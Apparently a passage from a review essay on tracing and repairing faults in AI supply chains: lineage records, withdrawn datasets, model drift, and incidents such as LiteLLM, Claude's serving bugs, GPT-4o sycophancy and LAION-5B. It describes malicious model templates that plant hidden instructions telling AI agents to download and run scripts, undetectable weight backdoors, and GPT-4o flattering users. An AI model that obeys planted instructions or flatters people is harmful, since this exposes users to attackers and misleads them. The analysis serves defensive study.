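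Later experiments suggest that location matters more for erasing information than for changing an answer. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights on personal details of invented people, such as phone numbers. They let each group's details change only a chosen 5 percent of the eligible weights, so the location was known. Existing unlearning methods largely stopped the models from revealing the details, but they did not target the right weights, and attacks could recover the details. When the researchers supplied the correct location, even a simple method erased the details well and resisted the attacks.

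The two results are compatible. An edit can make a model output "Portland" by overriding "Seattle" later in its computation, while the original information stays in the weights. Hase and colleagues measured the model's answer, and Boglioni and colleagues also tested whether the original information could come back. Causal tracing may also be a poor guide to where the information is stored, and nobody can check that location in an ordinary model. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) supports the view that location matters for removal. It tests its unlearning method with one stage left out at a time and concludes that finding the right part of the network contributed most.

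Editing is useful when a fault consists of a few known errors, such as a wrong dose for a drug. It works poorly for a bad dataset, because someone first has to list everything the model wrongly learned from it. Editors also have to check that a change applies to other wordings of the question and does not affect similar subjects. For example, an edit about Paris should not change which country the model places Marseille in.

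### The options compared

Even full retraining removes only the data that somebody has identified as faulty. In Roland and colleagues' test with half the labels missing, a model retrained on filtered data kept more knowledge of the unwanted subjects than one with routed modules. Retraining also produces a new model, so products built on the old one need new fine-tuning and testing.

| Repair | Completeness | Cost | Side effects |
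|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | Complete for the data identified as faulty | A whole training run and access to the data | Products built on the old model need rebuilding |
| SISA | The same, but only for data in the shards | From an eighth to three quarters of a full retraining in tests | Accuracy 2 to 19 points lower, even before any repair |
| Leaving out an expert (FlexOlmo) | Complete for the expert's own data, apart from any router tuning | Nothing at removal, but more computation for every input | Worse results on that owner's subject |
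| Deleting routed weights | Close to filtering, and better when labels are missing | Little at removal, about 5 percent of training in one test | Some loss of general or related knowledge |
| Machine unlearning | Often good by the model's answers, but further training can reverse it | A short period of extra training | Damage to related knowledge |
| Editing | Changes chosen answers, and may leave the old information in place | A small change to the weights for each fact | Possible errors on similar subjects |

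A company's place in the supply chain determines which of these methods it can use. Only the organisation that trains a model can choose SISA, experts or routing, and it has to do so before anyone knows of a fault. A customer that has downloaded the weights of an ordinary model can try unlearning or editing. A customer that only has access through an interface can do neither, and has to ask the supplier for a repair or switch to another model.

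## Measurements of deployed components and their documentation

A company can repair or replace a faulty component only if it knows that its product contains that component. Several research groups have counted the components in real systems and traced the records that connect them, and their findings give some idea of how often this is possible.

### The software around the models

Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, measured the open-source software that an AI system can depend on. They listed the jobs such a system needs done, including labelling data, training models and monitoring the finished product. They used a language model to suggest projects for each job, and kept a project only if a primary source, such as an AI lab's engineering blog, confirmed its use in production. This left 48 projects, with at least one for every job.

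The 48 projects list 4,664 packages as direct dependencies. Including the packages that those depend on in turn brings the total to 11,508. The projects contain about 83 million lines of code, and the packages they depend on add another 309 million, or nearly four lines for every line in the projects.

The sample is a plausible collection of software, not a random one, and probably few companies run all 48 projects. For software written in C and C++, Cesarano and Monperrus counted only direct requirements. They also left out anything that a program loads only when it runs, such as graphics drivers. The totals measure how much software an engineer might have to check, not how much of it is faulty, and they don't cover faults in model weights.

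Software packages are also the best-documented part of an AI system. A package manager records which version of each package a program uses, so an engineer can list the versions and go back to an earlier one. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that no such tool tracks how learned components depend on one another. A retrieval index, for example, stores each document as a list of numbers that an embedding model has computed from the text. To answer a question, the system converts the question into numbers too and looks for documents with similar ones. If a developer updates the embedding model but forgets to rebuild the index, the system compares numbers from two different models and returns less relevant documents without raising an error. A developer therefore can't safely replace the index or the embedding model without the other, even though they are separate parts.

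### Family trees on Hugging Face

Most public records of how models descend from one another are on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models and datasets. People who upload a model can name its parent (the model they started from) and its training data. *An Empirical Analysis of Machine Learning Model and Dataset Documentation, Supply Chain* (Stalnaker, Wintersgill and colleagues, 2025) analyzes these records for 760,460 models and 175,000 datasets, collected in July 2024. Uploaders named a parent for only 15.4 percent of the models and a training dataset for only 9.9 percent, although nearly all the models must have been trained on one. For 83.5 percent of the models, the records showed no link to any other model, as either parent or child.

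Some of those models really have no parent. For example, 5,660 shared the name of a popular beginners' exercise in which a program learns to land a simulated spacecraft, and people normally train such programs from scratch. But a blank field looks the same whether a model has no parent or its owner didn't name one. Even popular models can be poorly documented, such as an OpenAI image model that had 5.8 million downloads and an almost empty description.

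Recorded links between models and their parents can be wrong or ambiguous. Stalnaker and colleagues found 675 models that were listed as their own parent. In 16,477 cases, developers named the parent but not its owner. "Roberta-base" probably refers to Facebook's well-known model, but 39 other models on the site had the same name. The researchers assumed that developers meant the most popular one. This assumption is sensible for a survey, but riskier for an engineer who has to decide whether a product contains a faulty model.

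Newer figures suggest that the records have improved somewhat. In *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026) found a recorded parent for 750,495 of the 2,556,240 models whose records they retrieved in February 2026, or about 29 percent. They searched several fields in turn, so part of the increase may come from their method. According to *modelDNA* (2026), the parent field is still optional and Hugging Face does not verify it. Tests of a model's origin can fill some of the gaps, but the number of models to test is growing quickly. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) covered 1.86 million models, and by November 2026 Hugging Face had 3.27 million public model repositories.

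Reuse is heavily concentrated. In the 2024 records, 150 models each had at least 100 direct descendants, and DistilBERT, a small language model, had 5,240. In the 2026 records, the largest connected group contained 299,490 models, or 43.7 percent of the network that Wei and colleagues built from the recorded links.

The largest group's 43.7 percent share of the network doesn't measure how far one fault could spread, because two models belong to the same group if any chain of links joins them, regardless of the links' direction. If a developer merges a descendant of model A with a descendant of model B by combining their weights, A and B become part of one group, but a fault in A still can't reach B or B's other descendants. The largest group includes BERT, GPT-2 and Qwen, which different companies trained separately. To find out how far a fault could spread, an engineer has to count only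 the faulty model's descendants.

Tracing a fault through these family trees usually means dealing with other models' owners. Stalnaker and colleagues followed 53,151 chains from an original model to a final descendant. The median chain had four models and the longest had 40. In more than 80 percent of the chains, the owner of the last model owned none of the others. Many of the chains overlap, so families with many branches count more heavily in these figures.

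The 2026 network contained 270,177 adapters, more than any other kind of descendant. Correcting an underlying model would probably mean retraining its adapters, as with FlexOlmo's experts.

### Dependences that family trees leave out

A model can also depend on another without inheriting any of its weights. In *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?*, Adhikesaven, Sun and Min (2026) built ModSleuth, a system of AI agents that searches papers, model descriptions and code for such dependencies, then repeats the search for every component it finds. They first tried to do this by hand, but after many hours on a single model they still had no reasonably complete list.

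ModSleuth was applied to four language models with unusually thorough public documentation: Olmo 3, Nemotron 3 Super, DR Tulu and SmolLM3. It found 2,526 models and datasets in all, with chains of up to eight steps. A separate AI model checked the evidence for each link, and 1,654 of the links it confirmed lead back from the four models.

| What the upstream component did | Confirmed links |
|---|---|
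| Served as training data | 813 |
| Generated, filtered or otherwise shaped training data | 350 |
| Supplied weights | 28 |
| Helped developers evaluate or compare models | 360 |
| Inspired a method | 103 |

A family tree like the one Wei and colleagues drew would include only the 28 links through weights. For each of the four models, 75 to 82 percent of the links led to components from other organisations.

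Such a dependence is easy to miss. The description of SmolLM3 lists FineMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, as part of the model's training data. The makers of FineMath chose those pages with a classifier trained on ratings by one of Meta's Llama models. If Llama had consistently given bad ratings to good explanations of some topic, SmolLM3 would have been trained on fewer of them. SmolLM3's description doesn't mention Llama, so an engineer would have to read the documentation for both FineMath and the classifier to find the connection. Adhikesaven and colleagues report finding some dependences that even the models' developers didn't know about.

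These hidden links also affect redundancy. Olmo 3 comes from Ai2 and Nemotron 3 Super from Nvidia, so an operator might take them for independent models and use one to check the other. But Ai2 used a Qwen model to judge some of Olmo's answers during training, and Nvidia trained Nemotron with a scoring model built on a different Qwen model. If the Qwen models rewarded the same mistake, Olmo and Nemotron might both have learned it. Adhikesaven and colleagues did not test whether this happened, but they found that a few model families, most often Qwen and Llama, are used repeatedly in training other models.

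Their counts are lower bounds, because ModSleuth finds only what developers have published. The counts also come from four of the best-documented models available. A developer who publishes less will appear to depend on fewer components.

Much of the available information about a model is outside the model's own page. *ES-Trace* (Xu, Wang and Tan, October 2026) examined 26 models that write code, from ten publishers, and scored their documentation on 20 ethical topics, including consent, licensing, data contamination, energy use and workers' pay. A language model scored each topic from 0 to 5 by answering five yes-or-no questions about how specific the evidence was. The model pages alone averaged 1.77. The average rose to 2.82 when the papers, dataset descriptions and code linked from those pages were included.

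A tool that reads only the page can therefore report information as missing when the developer has published it. In an example from Xu and colleagues, a program that generates AI bills of materials found the technical paper for the model OLMo 2 but listed the model's energy use as missing, although the paper includes it.

Some of the linked documents described a different version of the model, or a different model. An engineer could find a complete account of the training data and not notice that it belongs to an earlier release.

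Reading only the model pages also gave a misleading picture of how documentation changed from one release to the next. Scores based on those pages alone had 14 large falls and 7 large rises, while scores that included the linked documents had 7 large falls and 16 large rises. The 20 topics only partly overlap with what an engineer needs to trace a fault, so the scores are a rough guide to traceability.

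### Datasets that stay in use after withdrawal

Withdrawing a dataset because of a serious problem may not stop people from using it. In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) reviewed nearly 1,000 papers that cited three collections of photographs of people. Microsoft and Duke University had withdrawn two of the collections, MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC, in 2019 after criticism over privacy and surveillance. Copies remained online, other researchers had already built new datasets from the photographs, and people kept publishing work that used them.

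Later studies offer only indirect evidence of how common this is. Stalnaker and colleagues found 34,159 cases in which a model's page named a training dataset that they could not match to a public dataset on Hugging Face. Some of these datasets have probably been taken down since, and others may be private, misspelled on the model's page or stored on another site. In all these cases, someone who suspects a problem with the data can't inspect it on Hugging Face.

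*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes Books3, a collection of 196,640 books from a pirate library. A Danish rights group forced its withdrawal in 2023, but developers had already trained LLaMA, BloombergGPT and other models on it, and the withdrawal did not change those models' weights.

Jewitt and colleagues also traced 232,270 chains from a dataset through a model to an application on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They linked the Pile, a large text collection that originally included Books3, to 2,139 applications. They linked ImageNet-1K, a version of the ImageNet photographs, to 1,709 applications through 243 models. They could follow only models with documented training data, which they put at 7.1 percent of those on Hugging Face, and only applications that a search of public code can find. The true numbers must be higher, as must the number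 of products whose developers nobody could warn about a problem in the data. Similarly, when researchers found illegal images in the LAION-5B dataset, nobody could list the models trained on it.

Their main subject is licences, but the results suggest how often a notice attached to a dataset reaches the applications built on it. In 15,678 chains, the dataset's licence required anyone who built on it to share their work on similar terms. The application at the end carried a licence of that type in only 739 of those chains, or 4.7 percent. Licences with few conditions were preserved in 95.1 percent of cases. Developers have a motive to drop a condition that limits what they can do, so they might take more care to pass on a warning about a fault. But a warning would pass through the same manually written pages, and the next developer could just as easily leave it out.

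### Models that change behind the same name

When customers use a model through an interface, the provider can replace the model without changing its name, and customers may see no sign of the change except different answers.

The best-known measurement comes from *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. In the first version of the study, each model was asked whether 500 numbers were prime, and accuracy fell from 97.6 percent in March to 2.4 percent in June. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime, so a model could do very well by always answering "prime". They also tested composite numbers and concluded that GPT-4 had mostly switched from calling numbers prime to calling them composite. The fall in accuracy therefore reflected a change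 in behaviour, not the loss of an ability to recognise primes.

Chen and colleagues then revised the test to include as many composite numbers as primes. On the revised test, accuracy fell from 84 percent to 51 percent, the figures that Cesarano and Monperrus cite. The June version therefore did little better than a model that gives the same answer to every question, which would score 50 percent. Chen and colleagues attributed part of the fall to the June version being less likely to reason step by step when asked to, so a different prompt might have recovered some of the lost accuracy.

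The right repair depends on this distinction. If the model has lost an ability, the product's maker needs the old version or another supplier. If the model only responds differently to the same instructions, rewriting them may be enough. In either case, a product that worked in March could have failed in June, and its maker would have had to find out why.

For a time, OpenAI let customers select either version of GPT-4 by its date, so researchers could compare the two. This contradicts Cesarano and Monperrus, who write that customers had no earlier version to go back to. A dated version protects a customer from unannounced changes only until the provider stops running it. After that, the customer can't restore the old system even with perfect records, because it never had the weights.

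Operators also have trouble noticing a change because their monitoring tools mostly track speed and error messages, which can stay the same when the answers get worse. A customer can test the model regularly, but small changes are hard to detect. Suppose a company asks 500 new questions each month and the model usually gets 90 percent right. By chance alone, the score would typically differ by about two percentage points from one month to the next. A change that affected only a few medical terms in a few accents, as in the hospital example, would be indistinguishable from this chance variation. To detect it, the company would have to test those terms and accents separately, which requires suspecting them in advance.

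Even when a company notices a problem, several things may have changed at once. Cesarano and Monperrus imagine a question-answering system that gets worse over two weeks in which its developers rebuild the document index, tighten a safety filter and edit the model's instructions. Unless the system has recorded which versions produced each answer, the developers can't easily separate the effects of these changes.

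### A scan of 3.27 million repositories

Checking a model's files is much easier than checking its behaviour, and researchers can do it for a whole site. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026. Five repositories, from two accounts, were malicious and had 2,428 downloads in total.

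All five used GGUF, a common file format for models that people run on their own computers. A GGUF file contains the model's weights and a chat template, a short program that arranges the conversation into the text the model receives. The scan examined 572,184 chat templates without running them, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026). It also looked for data added after the weights, which the software that loads a model never reads.

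At the end of two of the model files, the attacker had added a Windows program that could steal passwords and take control of the computer. The templates were harmless until the day of the scan, so a check a day earlier would have found nothing wrong. That day, the attacker changed them to make the models begin every answer with a command. A user who copied this command into Windows would extract and start the hidden program.

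The other three models targeted AI agents. When a user's message contained the words "What is", the template added a false instruction, which the user never saw, telling the agent to download and run a script.

These attacks were hard to notice but easy to undo, because the harmful material was separate from the weights. Düzgün's scanning tool can rebuild the file with a clean template and no hidden program, without changing the weights. Copies were harder to deal with. Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, but Cornelißen (2026), in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, found one of the files still available on Ollama, another model-sharing site, where it had 173 downloads. Cornelißen identified it by its hash, a short code computed from the file's contents. This method reliably finds exact copies, but it would miss a fine-tuned or compressed version, because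 changing even one weight produces a different hash.

Five repositories in 3.27 million is about one in 650,000, but other scans give much higher figures. The Next Web (2026) reported in May that the security company Protect AI had found about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious issues" in 51,700 of the more than four million models it had examined, which is over 1 percent. The figures probably differ mainly because the two scans counted different things. Düzgün counted only models that carried an actual attack, whereas a suspicious file might contain code that could do harm but doesn't.

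Neither figure measures how many models have learned something harmful or wrong. A scanner can read a chat template because the template is a program, and it can spot extra data because the file states where the weights should end. A learned backdoor consists only of the values of the weights, so the file has the right format and length, its template can be clean, and no single number looks out of place. The models that Souly and colleagues trained on 250 poisoned documents could pass such a scan, and so could a model that learned from mislabelled data. To find these faults, somebody has to run the model on inputs that reveal them.

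## Reports of incidents that had to be traced and repaired

Five incidents between 2023 and 2026 left records detailed enough to show how people cope once a fault has reached working products, whereas scans of public files only count faults. The incidents involved a software package, the servers that run a language model, an update to a chatbot, a collection of images, and tables of patient data.

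In four of the five incidents, the organisation responsible for the faulty component wrote much of the record. These organisations have logs that outsiders can't see, so their reports are often the only source for what went wrong and when, but they also have reasons to present their conduct favourably. Five cases can't establish how common such faults are.

### Two bad versions of a software package

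LiteLLM is a Python package that lets a program use language models from many providers. Developers install it 15 to 20 million times a week from PyPI, the main public index of Python packages. On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two versions that stole passwords and access keys from the computers they ran on.

An engineer at FutureSearch, which sells AI research tools, noticed the theft only because the attackers made a mistake. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) explains that the malicious code ran every time Python started and then started Python again, so copies multiplied until the engineer's machine crashed. The engineer hadn't chosen to install LiteLLM, which came as a dependency of a code editor plugin.

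The accounts disagree about how long the bad LiteLLM versions were available. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) places the first user report 1 hour 19 minutes after upload and PyPI's blocking of the files 2 hours 32 minutes after upload, with more than 119,000 downloads. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives a total of about 40 minutes. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* gives 46 minutes and 46,996 downloads, which would mean PyPI blocked the files before the first user report in its own timeline. PyPI's figures are probably the most reliable because it runs the index.

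Once the problem was reported, the fault was easy to isolate because it was limited to two versions of LiteLLM, which a developer could check for with one command. Whether a program had received a bad version depended mostly on how its developer had specified the dependency. A program that required exactly version 1.80.0 was safe, while one that allowed "1.80 or later" would have installed the newest version available. FutureSearch found 2,337 packages on PyPI that depended directly on LiteLLM, and 88 percent of them would have allowed a bad version. The count excludes packages that depended on LiteLLM only through another package.

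The repair was to revert to version 1.82.6. LiteLLM compared its releases from 1.78.0 to 1.82.6 with their source code and published a hash for each, so users could confirm they had a sound copy. A supplier of trained weights can't offer the same assurance. As Cesarano and Monperrus point out, repeating a training run doesn't reproduce the same weights bit for bit, so a matching hash doesn't prove that a model came from the training procedure its maker describes.

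The stolen keys kept working after the package was removed, until their owners replaced them, so every affected company had to work out which keys had been on its machines. Warning people was also difficult because, according to FutureSearch, the public discussion of the attack was closed from the account of LiteLLM's owner, and hundreds of automated accounts flooded it with spam.

Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run LiteLLM, write in *Security Townhall Updates* that they believe the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner that their build system used without pinning it to a specific version. Attackers had already tampered with Trivy. All the steps of LiteLLM's build process shared one environment, so the scanner could read the keys for publishing new releases. The company has since begun to separate testing, scanning and publishing, so that a bad component in one step can't reach the keys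 for another. This separation uses modularity to contain a fault even if no one can find it.

LiteLLM also shows a limit of redundancy. A company could use it to switch between several model providers, but access to all of them then depended on the same package.

### Conflicting symptoms on different hardware

When Anthropic's Claude models began giving worse answers in August 2025, locating the cause took much longer, even though one company controlled the models and the software that ran them. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes the problem to three separate faults in that software. The company runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Customers can reach it through Anthropic or through cloud services such as Amazon's Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI.

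| Fault | What users could see | Began | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for much longer texts | Worse answers from the model Sonnet 4 | 5 August | From 4 September, with Bedrock still unfinished in mid-September |
| A wrong setting on TPU servers | Stray Thai or Chinese characters, or obvious errors in code | 25 August | 2 September |
| An error in the compiler, which translates programs into instructions for the TPUs | Odd word choices, because the system sometimes discarded the likeliest next word | 25 or 26 August | 4 to 12 September, depending on the model |

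Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish these complaints from the usual ones, and it didn't open an investigation until late in the month. The first fault initially affected about 0.8 percent of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change to how the company spread requests across its servers made the fault much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests. Complaints rose sharply on the day of the change, but the engineers didn't immediately connect the two.

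The faults also affected users unevenly. The share of requests sent to the wrong server peaked at 0.18 percent on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004 percent on Vertex AI. A user whose request was misdirected was likely to be sent to the wrong server again, so a few people had repeated trouble while most had none. The two TPU faults affected only customers who used Anthropic's own service. Complaints from Bedrock customers could therefore have led an engineer to doubt that the TPUs were at fault, and misdirected requests would not have explained the Thai characters.

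In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers noticed that the TPUs sometimes dropped the most likely next word, and added a workaround. In August 2025 they corrected what they believed was the cause and removed the workaround. But the workaround had also been masking the compiler fault, an error in a fast, approximate method for finding the most likely words. As with the thermometer in Sculley and colleagues' work, a correct repair to one part exposed a problem in another. The newly exposed fault came and went depending on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether debugging tools were switched on. Replacing one part at a time is an unreliable test when inspecting the system changes the result.

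Having several kinds of hardware made the complaints harder to interpret, because the hardware, the model and the users' questions all varied at once. Redundancy helped once the engineers had reduced the compiler fault to a short piece of code, because they could then run the same small calculation on different processors. The code gave wrong results on TPUs and correct results on ordinary processors.

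Anthropic's usual tests had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company's privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. This protected users but made the faults harder to reproduce.

None of the three repairs required new training because the faults were in software connected to the models. This made it easy to act on a suspicion, and Anthropic reversed the change on Sonnet 4 even though it never reproduced the compiler fault there. It also switched to an exact method for finding the most likely words, which was slightly less efficient. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public log of the incident, marks it as resolved on 17 September, six weeks after the first fault appeared. Some users had suspected Anthropic of lowering quality to cope with demand. In the postmortem, the company insists that it never does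 this, but outsiders have no access to the logs that would confirm its claim.

### Replacing a model without knowing the cause

An OpenAI update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, made it flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI corrected this fault in the model's training in April 2025, much faster than Anthropic later corrected its software.

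According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and its own monitoring had made the problem clear. That night it reduced the worst of the behaviour by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

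The system prompt is separate from the weights, so OpenAI could change it within hours. The flattery came from training and was mixed in with everything else in the weights, but OpenAI still had the old model. It could correct the fault before anyone had located it, by replacing the whole new model with the old one.

OpenAI later gave a tentative explanation. During training, OpenAI scores the model's answers with several reward signals and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

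Suppose the main signal makes up 60 percent of the total score and prevents flattery as long as its share stays above 40 percent. Three changes each lower that share by 10 points. Any one alone would leave it at 50 percent, which is enough, but all three together leave it at 30 percent. Undoing any one change would raise it only to 40 percent, which isn't enough. An engineer who tested the changes one at a time would wrongly clear all three, as in the hiring tool with two faulty programs.

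OpenAI had also tested the combined model before release. Its standard tests looked good, but none measured flattery. A small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway, which it now calls the wrong decision.

The user trial was a weaker check than it seemed because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback used to train the update. If people reward flattery, training on their ratings will push a model towards flattery, which will then raise its score in the trial. This is a common-cause failure, in which a component and the check on it fail for the same reason. The testers' impressions were valuable because they came from a different source.

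It is harder to say how much weight OpenAI should have given the testers at the time, because its review doesn't include how often testers have similar doubts about updates that turn out well. If they nearly always do, holding back every update that testers doubt would block most good updates.

The rollback removed the update's improvements along with the flattery, and keeping any of them would have meant training another model. It also could not reverse any effect the model had already had on people who took its advice.

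### A dataset with no list of its descendants

OpenAI could correct its model for everyone because it controlled the only copies, but thousands of strangers could have had copies of the faulty LAION-5B dataset. Published by the nonprofit LAION, it contains 5.8 billion links to images on the web, with captions. Developers used parts of it to train Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator.

*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023), a Stanford Internet Observatory report published in December 2023, showed that some of the links in LAION's dataset led to images of child sexual abuse. No product failure had pointed to the dataset. Thiel looked at links that LAION's filter had rated unsafe and compared the images with digital fingerprints of known abuse material. US law bars most researchers from viewing such images, so the Canadian Centre for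 Child Protection checked the matches. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023) reported 3,226 suspected images, of which outside organisations had confirmed 1,008.

In August 2022, a Hugging Face user had already reported an entry whose caption suggested abuse. Seven months later, one of the dataset's engineers replied that the link was dead and that they had removed the entry. Nothing in 404 Media's account suggests that the report led to a wider search.

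LAION withdrew the dataset on the day Thiel's report came out. In its account of the repair, LAION (2024) complains that it learned of the findings only a day earlier, from a journalist, although the researchers had known for weeks or months. The withdrawal had limited effect because other people had copies. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* notes that an open dataset is hard to clean or recall when no central authority hosts it.

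Cleaning LAION-5B took eight months. Child-protection organisations gave LAION about 16 million hashes of known abuse images and links. LAION had already computed hashes of its own images in early 2023 to detect tampering, so it could compare the two sets without opening the images. It removed 2,236 matching links and published the cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024.

Publishing a repaired dataset created a new risk because anyone could compare it with the original to find the removed links. To reduce this risk, LAION also removed about 65 million other entries that its filters flagged as suspicious. The comparison now yields mostly harmless links, and people who still hold the original can use the comparison to clean their copies.

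LAION calls 2,236 links an upper limit and expects that many of them no longer work. But the limit covers only material that the child-protection organisations had already catalogued. Thiel's report describes its own count as a significant undercount, partly because such catalogues are incomplete. Uncatalogued images could therefore remain in the cleaned version.

The repair changed the datasets but not the models already trained on them. Nobody had to register before training a model on LAION-5B, so no list of those models exists. Even for well-known models, developers disputed which data they had used. Stability AI, which funded Stable Diffusion's development, told 404 Media that it had trained its own models on a filtered part of the dataset and that another company, Runway, had released version 1.5. Google said it had used only an older LAION collection, for a research model it never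 released.

Thiel's report recommended that people stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 unless they had added safety measures, according to Courthouse News. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that Runway removed an older version of Stable Diffusion from Hugging Face only in the week that LAION published its cleaned dataset. Runway described the removal as the planned retirement of a model it no longer maintained. Deleting the page would not have affected copies already downloaded.

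It is also unclear how much retraining would have achieved. The dataset certainly contained abuse images, and Thiel's report says they probably influenced the models. But it also says that a model can combine what it learned separately about children and about sexual activity, so a model trained on the cleaned dataset might still be able to produce abuse images.

In 2025, Amazon found hundreds of thousands of suspected child sex abuse images and other items in data it had gathered for AI, and removed them before training its models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data* (2026). The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026) reports that the data came from outside sources and that Amazon lacked details of its origin that might have helped investigators.

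### Patient data of unknown origin

An incident from 2026 concerns two tables of patient data, one on stroke and one on diabetes, whose origin nobody has been able to establish. Both were on Kaggle, a Google-owned site where anyone can upload data, and researchers had used them to build models that predict a patient's risk. Gibson, White and colleagues examined the tables in *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance in clinical prediction model research*.

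Gibson and colleagues traced the datasets forward by searching for published papers that used them. The Medical Republic's *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets* summarises their findings. Doctors had probably used three of the models from these papers in practice, and a patent for a medical device cited one. Developers had built 11 more into tools for computers or phones, and two of these, both stroke-risk calculators, were still online. The search would have missed any model that a clinic or company built privately and nobody wrote about.

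The data may still be correct, but without the missing records nobody can find out whether the patients are real, how they were measured, or which rows to correct. The remaining option is to stop using the data, which depends on many separate decisions by journals, developers and clinics. Retracting an article, for example, doesn't switch off a calculator built from its model. By July 2026, journals had retracted seven articles that used the datasets, according to QUT (2026), the university where Gibson works.

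Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* (2026) publicised the researchers' concerns in May. Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement* (2026) reports that in early July another group defended its use of the stroke dataset by calling it "widely adopted". The group misread the work criticising the dataset as support, citing its count of more than 100 articles. That dataset was still available in late July. Kaggle had removed a different questionable stroke dataset, but for copyright infringement.

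### Control, versions and the speed of repair

| Incident | How people noticed | Time to locate the fault | Could they isolate it? | Repair | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | A bug in the malicious code crashed a computer | Between one and two hours | Yes, by blocking two versions | Return to an earlier version | Stolen keys |
| Claude's servers | Users complained | About a month for the first fault | Yes, once engineers had separated the three faults | Rollbacks and corrected software | An unfinished repair on Bedrock |
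| GPT-4o | User feedback and monitoring after release | OpenAI has only a probable cause | Partly, through the system prompt | Return to the previous model in about a day | Effects on users, and the loss of the update's improvements |
| LAION-5B | An outside researcher searched for illegal images | 16 months after the first user's warning | Only at the source, since copies remained | A cleaned dataset after eight months | Old copies and an unknown number of models |
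| Kaggle patient data | Researchers investigated the data's origin | Origin still unknown | No, because the stroke data stayed online | Retractions of some articles | Risk calculators and possible clinical use |

Faults in separate parts weren't always repaired faster. OpenAI removed GPT-4o's fault within days, although it was spread across the model's weights, while the first of Anthropic's faults took a month to correct, although they were in connected software. OpenAI had an earlier model that it trusted more, and it controlled every copy of the new one. LiteLLM's users could also return to an earlier version, but each had to install it. The models trained on LAION-5B had no such earlier version to return to, so repair would have required finding each model, persuading its owner to act and training a replacement.

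The five faults differ in too many ways for a fair test of modularity. The comparison is also skewed towards organisations that kept good enough records to write a timeline, and those records probably helped them repair the fault.

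## Engineering records and controls, and what practitioners report

In several of these incidents, recovery depended on having an earlier version to return to, or on knowing who had received the faulty one. Cesarano and Monperrus describe four properties that would make such recoveries routine, and argue that AI systems currently lack all of them:

- *Verifiability*: an outsider can check that a component is what its producer claims.
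- *Versioning*: an operator can record a set of component versions that work together and restore that set later.
- *Observability*: when a system's behaviour changes, its operator can notice and can tell which component's change was responsible.
- *Traceability*: an operator can list a component's ancestors and descendants.

Engineers have a partial remedy for each gap, though some of the remedies exist only as proposals or prototypes.

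### A bill of materials for a model

The usual remedy for poor traceability is an AI bill of materials. Developers often write it in CycloneDX, a format already used to list the packages in ordinary software, so that a program can search it. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026) adds fields for a model's hash, its training data and the settings it runs with. An entry for the hospital's speech-to-text model might look like the one below, which uses invented values but takes its three run-together field names from the paper.

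| Field | Entry | How it could help an engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Name and version | Dictation model 4.2, released 3 March | Compare the date with the day the sepsis scores changed |
| modelReference | A SHA-256 hash of the model file | Check whether another copy is exactly the same model |
| Parent model | Open speech model 2.0 | Look for the same fault in other descendants |
| trainingDataSource | Recordings from two named hospitals, with conditions of access | Ask which accents the recordings include |
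| inferenceContext | Weights compressed to 8 bits, running on a GPU | Test whether compression caused the errors |

The release date alone might save the sepsis company weeks, but only if somebody shows it the entry. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that a bill of materials describes one component and does not link to the bills of other components. To find which products contain a faulty dataset, someone would have to collect the bills of every product that might contain it.

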